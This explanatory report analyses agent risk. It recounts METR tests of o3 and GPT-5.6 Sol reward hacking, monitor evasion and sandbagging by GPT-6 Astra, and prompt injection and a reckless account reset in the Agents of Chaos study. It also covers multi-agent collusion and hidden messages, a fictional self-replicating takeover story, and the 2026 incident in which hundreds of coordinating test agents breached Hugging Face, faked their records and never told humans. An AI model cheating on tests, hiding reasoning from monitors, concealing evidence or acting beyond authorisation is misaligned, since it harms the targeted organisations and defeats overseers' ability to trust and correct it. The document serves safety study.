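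METR's staff then tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating. They added one of four instructions to the prompt for a task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although it may have noticed that the story was contrived. The people who attempted METR's tasks were paid partly according to their scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

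These results seriously weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that common sense and plain instructions would prevent reward hacking. o3 had the common sense and received the instruction, but it cheated anyway. METR gave o3 no reward for a high score, so the most likely explanation is the old one, that o3 had learned in training that such tricks are rewarded.

Whether this refutes Christiano depends on what counts as serious. In 2025 METR considered the cheating fairly benign, because o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR made that judgment a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR worried more about what such training rewards. A model willing to cheat can outscore one that isn't, and a model with hidden aims might cheat to stop training from removing them. Cheating could also hold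 back automated safety research more than other AI research, because success in safety is harder to measure.

o3 fell well short of a human worker on long tasks, and it already cheated on purpose. That is serious enough for Christiano's hope to have failed. In fairness, his argument concerned agents whose models had not learned to maximise a measured result. His mistake was about what developers would build, and nobody has shown that the agents he described would behave as o3 did.

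### When cheating spoils the measurement

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the task length at which the model fails half the time. It normally counts runs with cheating as failures, but for Sol it also tried other rules.

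| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, the rate given in the recent report quoted earlier, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as about 16 months of progress. Leaving out the runs with cheating doesn't solve the problem, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. Counting those runs as failures probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. METR trusted none of the three figures and relied on other test results and the general trend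 to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR also found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report this, the company would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring Sol internally, sharing the incidents it found, and not training the model on whether its written reasoning looked good. But in some of the incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

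### How far people can trust written reasoning

o3's reasoning was still readable in 2025, although the style had changed. METR built a program to flag reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. METR's staff then read the reasoning that the program had flagged and found the same plans that o3 had described in its answers. The writing was terse and often not in complete sentences. Christiano's forecast that trained agents would work in comprehensible-looking steps was therefore holding up, with some wear.

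The harder question is whether models leave important things out. Researchers often test this by giving a model a question with a hint about the answer and checking whether it mentions the hint if it used it. Models often use the hint without mentioning it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which METR published in August 2025, tests whether such omissions matter.

METR's staff tested two Claude models from Anthropic and one Qwen model on mathematical questions that the models had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, so that guessing wouldn't help. The staff added clues to the questions, 131 in all, that pointed to the answers and ranged from simple statements to puzzles. A model that then answered correctly must have used the clue. The staff also measured how well each model could work out a clue without writing anything.

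Some clues were too complex for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model may have left out both the clue and the steps that led from it to the answer. The models did worse under a stricter standard that required them to acknowledge the clue itself. They also often failed to mention simple clues, which they could use without writing out their reasoning.

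Omissions of this kind did little to stop detection. METR used o3 to judge from the question, reasoning and answer whether a run had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that hadn't. But if misbehaviour were rare, say 1 run in 1,000, a detector this accurate would still raise about 38 false alarms for every true one.

The experiment's prompt may also have made detection easier. One of the Claude models ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make the models use them, which could also have made them mention clues more often. The results held up under modest attempts to get the models to disguise their reasoning. But using a clue is only a stand-in for planning sabotage, which a model would have more reason to hide.

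Later in 2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticised how other researchers had interpreted the hint tests. Counting every unmentioned hint as unfaithful reasoning assumes that everything happening inside a model could be written out neatly as a series of steps. People also leave out most of what went on in their brains when they explain a decision, and we don't usually conclude that they are lying.

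Together these results suggest that both forecasts about faithfulness were right for work the model finds easy. For difficult work, written reasoning in 2025 was still a good guide to the model's actual reasoning. The protection this gives depends on whether dangerous plans stay too difficult for a model to work out silently, which becomes less certain as silent reasoning improves.

### Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that overseers can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on certain sabotage tasks. According to The Stack, the model card calls the decline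 in monitorability "substantial" and finds it across most lengths of output. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of a model's control over its own reasoning rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

These findings mostly concern what Astra can do when asked to hide, and are much weaker evidence of whether it would hide unasked. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits METR's results from the year before. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol.

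METR's warning about Sol's successors applies here. Astra may have fewer flags because it behaves better or because it reveals less of its bad behaviour, and the drop in monitorability makes the second explanation harder to rule out. It would help to know how many flags came from Astra's actions and how many from its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment besides reading what a model writes.

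Astra's design also bears on habryka's forecast of internal reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses looped transformers, which run the same layers of the network several times and so allow more computation before the model writes its next word. Several safety experts were alarmed because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo points out that Pachocki and several colleagues put their names to a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile".

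habryka predicted that internal reasoning would become dominant. That has not happened, since OpenAI still relies on monitors that read what Astra writes, but his forecast looks much more plausible after September 2026 than it did a year earlier.

### Which assumptions have survived

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's assumption that a model won't know it is running an agent no longer holds. METR observed Sol showing considerable awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test it was in.

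Their point that agents have to write long plans in readable notes has held up better. When Sol tried to get another copy to conceal evidence, it had to send that copy an instruction, and OpenAI found out. Current agents still have to put most of a long plan into words, because the work is too complicated to redo silently at every step. Designs that allow more silent reasoning would weaken this protection.

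Nobody has properly tested Christiano's idea of rewarding an agent for each step that looks sensible to an overseer, at least not in a leading agent. It might avoid the kind of cheating that o3 learned. But a commenter on his essay warned that an agent trained to win another model's approval may learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. METR likewise expects some form of reward hacking wherever a judge gives the reward, because a model can learn to convince the judge without doing what the user wants.

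Readable reasoning also depends on what developers do when they catch an agent cheating. METR advises against the obvious remedy, penalising the model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, because experiments suggest that under strong pressure the model learns to get past the monitor and goes on cheating. METR prefers to fix the loophole in the task, which is more work. Christiano expected agents to be readable because readable agents would work best. Companies now have to protect that readability deliberately, which may mean giving up more efficient designs such as Astra's.

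## The view that agents bring dangers of a new kind

On both views described so far, the danger depends mainly on what training does to the model. Other researchers think an agent could do great harm even if training produced exactly the model its developers wanted. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 unsolved problems, including one titled "Agentic LLMs Pose Novel Risks".

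"Novel" there seems to mean new compared with a chatbot, since they point to agents' greater autonomy, longer tasks and lighter supervision. The condition in Christiano's footnote is stricter, so a danger can be new in this sense without meeting it. For example, they warn that pursuing a goal can lead an agent to deceive people and seek power, but that danger was already central to the takeover models of 2023.

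### Testing for novelty and size

A danger is new if it depends on a step that is missing from the takeover scenarios, in which flawed training produces a model that seeks power.

A quick way to check whether a proposed danger is new is to suppose that the model is aligned with its developer's intentions. If that would prevent the catastrophe, the proposed mechanism is at most a new route to the old danger of misaligned models. If the catastrophe could still happen, its cause lies outside the model, but it isn't necessarily new. Ordinary misuse also passes this check, and people worried about misuse long before 2023.

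The test for size covers how likely the harm is, how bad it could get, and whether people could recover from it. Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI, provides a comparison. Suppose a mechanism has a 50% chance of causing a great disaster, but people would recover from 99 in 100 such disasters. It then adds 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, to the risk of existential catastrophe, which is a twentieth of Carlsmith's figure. If agents have already cut the old risk to 1.9%, as in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's modest revision, the added risk is about a quarter of what remains.

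A mechanism can also matter by making a known kind of catastrophe more likely. If it raised Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that power-seeking gets out of control from 0.4 to 0.5, his total risk estimate would rise from 9.9% to 12.4%. That increase is about five times the risk added by the disaster in the example.

### Goals in ordinary language

Anwar and colleagues point out that goals in plain language, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini welcomed, leave a lot unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space won't list every file it must keep. AI researchers call this the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything an action should leave unchanged. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which agents filled such gaps with unwarranted assumptions and took risky actions as a result.

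Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer, and 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher told an agent called Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some searching, it offered to reset the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher agreed, and agreed again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall, but the password stayed in the mailbox on the provider's server.

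Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, because Ash didn't consider what else the reset would destroy. But that doesn't fully explain the case. Anwar and colleagues suggest that agents should ask people when instructions are unclear, and Ash did, but it asked the researcher, who wasn't its owner and had no right to approve the reset.

Almost anyone can also give an agent a goal, because goals can be written in plain language. In April 2023 an anonymous user told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It searched the web for information on nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. Still, the user had deliberately given it the kind of goal that, in models of AI takeover, arises by accident in training.

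Neither problem requires a misaligned model. A model that did what its developer intended would probably refuse to destroy humanity, but a malicious user can look for one that hasn't been trained to refuse. Both problems violate the assumption that a system's goals come from its developers' training process. A catastrophe could follow if a user gave a destructive goal to an agent far more capable than ChaosGPT, and the agent made copies of itself that nobody could stop, even after the police had arrested the user.

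One essay argues that misused AI could cause an existential catastrophe without being able to plan or understand power. A person can supply the strategy and use the system for its skill, much as the United States used Stuxnet, a computer worm with no aims of its own, to attack Iranian nuclear centrifuges. If that is right, agents make some misuse easier, but much of the danger would exist without them.

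### Memory and learning after release

A language model's weights normally stay the same after release, but an agent's memory changes as it works. Voyager, the Minecraft agent mentioned earlier, saves the skills it works out and reuses them. Anwar and colleagues worry that an agent which keeps learning might pick up dangerous abilities or undo its earlier safety training. It might also come across information about the system that monitors it and learn to evade that system. They present these mostly as open questions.

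The agents in the 2026 study ran on OpenClaw, a freely available scaffold that stores an agent's personality, operating instructions and long-term memory in text files. OpenClaw puts the main files into the prompt at every turn. The agent can edit all of them, including the operating instructions, so it can rewrite the readable text that was supposed to let people control it.

Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, showed how quickly behaviour can change. A researcher asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner later reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that the same person had made the same requests of both, apparently to learn how their files were organised. Mira then said it would stop complying with the researcher's file requests. This was an improvement, but testing Mira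 before the warning would have led to the wrong conclusion about how it behaved afterwards. Shapira and colleagues also report unsafe practices spreading between agents.

Agents that learn from saved notes can change their behavior after release even though the model's weights stay fixed, so developers can't assume that tests before release describe the system people will use. Suppose thousands of agents help to run a power grid and learn from a shared memory. If one of them records a way around a slow safety check as a useful shortcut, the others may adopt it, and they could then skip the check when the grid needs it. This could happen even if the model is not misaligned.

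This danger looks manageable for now. The agents in the study rarely used their freedom to plan and schedule their own work. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and they often got stuck while setting themselves up. People can also compare a text file with an earlier version and restore the earlier one. They would lose that advantage if developers let an agent's weights change after release, because nobody can read a change in the weights the way they can read a note.

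### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that manages an inbox has to read email from strangers. The scaffold puts those emails into the same prompt as the owner's instructions, so the model receives both as one sequence of text. A stranger can therefore put an order in an email, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Shapira and colleagues consider it a structural feature of such agents rather than a fixable bug, because the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from information.

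The researchers' own attempts had mixed results. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false warning that their data was about to be wiped. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. It also ignored orders written in a picture, fake commands to switch off its safety settings, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags.

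Simpler requests worked better. After a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner complained and said that time was short, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. The agents seem to have paid much more attention to whether a request looked harmful than to who was making it, so an attacker might do better with an ordinary request than with an override code. The study looked for examples of failure and didn't measure how often agents fail, so the failed attacks don't show that agents are safe from attacks of that kind.

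Another AI system can also write the hidden instructions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned this kind of trick. They asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When they told it that another model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it got scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when told that people would do the scoring. This is a new method of reward hacking, and it weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal that a weaker, trusted model should grade an agent's plans, because a plan could contain instructions to the grader.

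That experiment involved a model that cheats, but most prompt injection needs only a cooperative model that follows instructions from the wrong person. A system can therefore be unsafe even if it tries to do what people ask. An attacker could cause a catastrophe by writing a message that makes each agent pass it on and then do some damage. Many agents run on the same few models, and Anwar and colleagues note that tricks that get past one model's safety training often work on others. If such agents ran banks, hospitals and electricity networks, one message could disable many of these services at once. But the attacker would not necessarily gain lasting control, and companies could block the message or switch the agents off, provided people could still run the services without them.

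### Many agents, each of them safe

Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Their report therefore applies a novelty test of its own, and it still finds plenty to discuss. It describes three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways.
- Conflict, in which agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse than one they could have reached together.
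- Collusion, in which agents cooperate although other people need them to compete, as sellers in a market should.

Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with a simulated driving task. They trained one model to move right for an emergency vehicle, following American practice, and another to move left, following Indian practice. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each driver followed a sensible rule, so inspecting either one alone would have revealed no fault. However, the researchers built the conflict into the training, and cars that could exchange a message might avoid it.

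Faster systems leave people less time to notice such a clash. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Later research concluded that the programs had worsened the crash but had not started it. Most prices recovered the same day, so the crash was a small event by the test for size.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments that have since found similar effects in groups of language model agents. In a simulated market where competing firms chose how much to produce, agents learned to divide the market and keep profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. In another experiment, a population of agents settled on shared conventions and developed a collective bias that the agents didn't show when tested alone. Anwar and colleagues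 describe work in which agents hid messages to each other in innocent-looking text, in some cases despite explicit instructions not to.

Aligning each agent more closely with its user doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because users want different things. Two agents that faithfully serve rival companies will compete with each other, so people can't make AI safe just by working on one system at a time.

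Agents could cause a catastrophe in at least two ways. Rival armies might use them to recommend or carry out military moves. If each side's agents respond within seconds to the other's, a misunderstanding could become a war before any commander understands what is happening. Humans could also lose control more slowly, through competition between companies. Companies that let agents act alone may outcompete those that wait for human approval, which gives each company a reason to stop requiring it. If this continued long enough, no company or government could take back control without ruinous losses, even if no agent had ever tried to seize it.

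Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in February 2025 that they knew of no case in which a group of advanced agents had developed goals or agency of its own, or in which such collective agency posed an obvious risk. That was well over a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Pierucci and colleagues are more hopeful about these risks than the word "catastrophe" suggests, because people design the rules by which agents interact. They propose to reproduce a harmful pattern in a simulation with explicit rules and then change one rule at a time. In one such experiment, agents read a shared news feed modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The experimenters vary each item's position and number of likes to learn which of these makes agents herd, meaning that they choose whatever others have chosen. Researchers can then redesign the feed and check the results against real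 networks.

They also cite evidence that telling agents not to collude can fail when they benefit from colluding, whereas external enforcement reduced collusion. This fits Christiano's suspicion that alignment research might be aimed at the wrong target, because work on a single model would never reveal that a feed needs a different design. It is less clear who would change the rules once different companies' agents meet on the open internet.

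### Plans borrowed from a model without goals

Early writers on AI risk mostly imagined systems that had goals from the start and slowly became more intelligent. People would have had a warning period in which goal-seeking systems existed but planned badly. According to an argument posted on an online forum after language models became popular, that period may never come. Developers built models that are good at planning and forecasting but have no goals of their own. When somebody builds a system that pursues a goal, it can use one of these models to plan.

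The writer added that such help can benefit machines more than people. Suppose research raises a language model's planning ability from slightly below human level to human level. People gain little, because they could already plan that well, but a goal-seeking system with poor judgement gains a lot. Safety research that merely makes models more reliable could therefore make a later takeover easier, unless it also works on the goal-seeking system. The writer concluded that it might be better for agents to arrive early, before the models they could consult become too capable.

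This mechanism does require a misaligned system, although the model that system consults can be entirely harmless. It contradicts the assumption that dangerous goals will first appear in systems too weak to pursue them effectively. The catastrophe would still be the familiar AI takeover, but it would come with less warning.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe. The experimenters tried to produce code with deliberate security holes, using a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model whose safety training they had bypassed. Neither model alone succeeded in more than 3% of attempts. Together they succeeded in 43%, because the experimenters gave the harmful parts of the job to the weaker model and the difficult but innocent parts to the capable one, which therefore never had to do anything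 that looked wrong. People chose the goal in this case, but a weak system with its own goal could divide up its work in the same way.

Part of the argument is out of date, because in 2026 the best planners and the best agents are mostly the same models. This narrows the gap in ability between models without goals and agents that have them. Agents also went through a warning period, since the ones ARC Evals tested in 2023 completed only the easiest tasks. The argument still applies to small agents that anyone can run at home and connect to a stronger model over the internet. The company that runs the stronger model can watch for suspicious requests, but the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that many of those requests would look innocent.

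### A story in which they combine

Each mechanism might be manageable alone but much harder to manage in combination with the others. A fictional 2023 scenario from a training programme for AI safety researchers traces one such combination through to its outcome. Its creators offer it as an illustration, not a prediction.

In the story, volunteers publish thousands of specialised agents that hire one another for small jobs. One group builds an agent that can rewrite its own scaffold and tells it to raise its average score on tests such as chess and mathematics. The group adds a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself, which returns an error when it tries. The agent treats the error as a fault in its own code and gets another language model to help it find a way round. The next day its developers find copies on their server, switch it off, and see that new test results are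 still arriving from elsewhere.

People then write programs that find and delete the copies. These catch the obvious ones, so the ones that hide best survive, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Some copies save whole language models in case companies cut off access, and others bribe or threaten people. The copies also fight over computing power until banks, supply chains and electricity networks fail. By the time one agent wins public support by repairing the damage, it controls most of the infrastructure.

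The agent in this story pursues a test score and gathers computing power because that helps to raise the score, as models of AI takeover from 2023 would predict. The story is new in that nobody has trained a powerful misaligned model. The early improvements all happen in the scaffold, and the language models don't change until late in the story. The agent also doesn't need to deceive anyone at first, because selection among its copies produces evasive behaviour without the agent planning it. Tests before release would have found little, and the developers' tests in a closed environment did go well.

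The story is least convincing in the middle, where the agent has to keep improving for a long time by rewriting its scaffold while it depends on models that other people run. The agent's creators give it new tools for getting out of dead ends but acknowledge that earlier attempts at this failed. Improvements to scaffolds alone may run out quickly. The story also has people respond slowly and ineffectively at nearly every stage. An agent built on a 2026 model would start out far more capable, so less of the plot would depend on the scaffold, but the usual questions about the model's own training would then apply.

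### Are these old dangers by new routes?

A sceptic can reply that most of these mechanisms are old problems in a new form, and that the rest would cause accidents or crimes but nothing comparable to a takeover. This reply is more convincing for some of the mechanisms than for others.

| Mechanism | Needs a misaligned model? | Is it an old danger? | Is it too small to rival takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
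| Gaps in a plain-language goal | No | Yes | Probably |
| Goals set by malicious people | No | Yes, as misuse | Not necessarily |
| Memory and learning after release | No | Partly | Yes, while people can read and restore the memory |
| Hidden instructions | Usually not | New to takeover models, familiar in computer security | Yes at present, less surely if agents run vital services |
| Many interacting agents | No | New to the main takeover models, though others had described it | Unclear |
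| Borrowed plans | Yes | Yes | No, if it makes takeover itself more likely |

The sceptic's reply works best against the argument about gaps in plain-language goals. Ash's reset repeats a problem that AI researchers had studied for decades, and better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind. The sceptic is only partly right about borrowed plans. They are an old danger too, but anything that removes the warning before a takeover could matter as much as a new danger, as the example with Carlsmith's figures showed. Alignment research would still be aimed at the right problem, though, so borrowed plans don't justify Christiano's word "misguided".

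The sceptic is right that hidden instructions resemble a problem computer security has long dealt with, in which outsiders trick a program into misusing its authority. The usual remedy is to keep commands separate from data, but a language model can't reliably do that. The danger is therefore new in practice, and research on a model's goals does little to reduce it. It is a danger of damage and crime rather than catastrophe until people give agents much more authority over systems that cannot safely stop.

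The sceptic's reply is weakest on interacting agents. Manheim described multi-agent failures in 2019, and Critch and Krueger wrote about the risks of delegating to many AI systems in 2020, so the sceptic can say that even this idea predates the footnote. But the idea had not shaped most safety research by 2025, when Hammond and colleagues found that the vast majority of such work still considered one AI system at a time, often with one person.

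It is harder to judge whether the harm is large enough to be catastrophic. The experiments concern blocked ambulances and simulated markets, and people recovered from the crash of 2010 within hours. The harm from a war, or from an economy that people could no longer take back from agents without doing serious damage, could be permanent, but no experiment has shown that the small failures grow into such large ones. Nobody has estimated the probability of this risk, as Carlsmith did for takeover. The case that agents bring a new danger as large as the old one relies mainly on this mechanism, and for now it is supported more by argument than by evidence.

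## Agents acting without authorisation: the cases and their scale

Between 21 July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during tests it was running. None of the three had intended this. In the largest case hundreds of agents worked together, so it is the best evidence so far on whether interacting agents pose a danger that the takeover accounts of 2023 missed.

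### A message board that nobody planned

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It used a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

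Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on one of these would look for another way to pass. One of the few things they could reach outside their sandboxes was a shared store of software packages, where they discovered they could leave notes for one another. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

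The habit began in training in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through the store. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym test took administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, started a fresh copy of the store, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

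In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents’ actions and written reasoning.

About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They invented personal mailboxes and rules for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's plan. They eventually added digital signatures, after one agent accidentally impersonated another. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

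On 10 July an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. It posted the credentials on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract private data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in total.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They also misused an account at another company and broke into a test system that a customer of a third company was running. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

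### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass their test, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the program, such as faking their records or swapping the target for an easier one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

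OpenAI had not included the check that the agents expected. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, saying the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped. Either way, the agents were after a pass mark they had not earned, which is reward hacking.

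Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That fits this motive, but the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One carried on anyway, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined it.

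A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had proposed the email complied. But in all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the authority.

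The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about tricking the scorer, hardly ever about tricking people. Their aims are known because they did not alter their written reasoning.

### Who noticed, and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 27 June, for example, an alarm led staff to agents using the package store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the store crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand that agents were coordinating.

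Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. It did not realise that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, 12 days after they had reached the internet. It was investigating a separate alarm about its own systems when it found credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

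The agents behind that alarm ran on another unreleased model. They had regained administrator control using material that earlier agents had left in the package store, so they didn't have to rediscover the method. This is a small real example of agents passing on bad habits through a shared memory.

Most of the attacking agents had stopped long before anyone at OpenAI knew about them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of all eleven agents that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs but could not identify it.

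### How much of this was new

The accounts of 2023 described reward hacking as one of the two main routes to takeover, so the agents' reason for cheating was familiar. The attack also fails the novelty test described earlier, because agents that shared their developer's intentions would not have carried it out. But the 2023 accounts barely mention agents with different tasks finding one another, dividing up the work and recruiting newcomers.

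Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. The scorer runs only after an agent has handed in its work and shut down, so no single agent could study it and use what it learned. Agents about to finish therefore left behind programs that would report to the board when the scorer started. Others took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances. One reluctant agent, which had a large budget left, decided the sacrifice was rational after others told it to go ahead for the sake of the team.

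The agents may also have mistaken each other's messages for orders. A quarter of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. This resembles prompt injection, except that the messages came from agents with the same aim.

Other evidence suggests that the coordination also came from training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to channels they weren't supposed to use. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that unauthorised communication had stayed about as common throughout, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents shouldn't have, had risen sharply. This training also rewarded agents when their cheating worked. By 6 July the habit was in the model's weights, so erasing the notes that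 day could not remove it.

It is also unclear how much the break-in itself depended on the group. OpenAI attributes the main chain of events to one instance of the research model, but Wijk and colleagues say different agents found the first way in and took control of a server. If OpenAI is right, one persistent agent might have done much of the damage, while the others mainly made the attack faster and wider. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the AI system they used to analyse the transcripts may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was.

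The Hugging Face case therefore gives only partial support to the idea of a new kind of risk, because research on reward hacking was aimed at the right cause. But OpenAI had designed its test assuming the agents were isolated from one another, and studying one agent at a time would not have shown what 1,200 of them would do together. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up such boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done so too.

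### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found that the models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was doing an exercise in which an agent breaks into a practice system to retrieve a flag. The instructions said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but the environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests.

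Anthropic says the models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products, but had their usual safety training. It did not notice any of the three incidents when they happened. It began its review on 23 July, found all three by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July.

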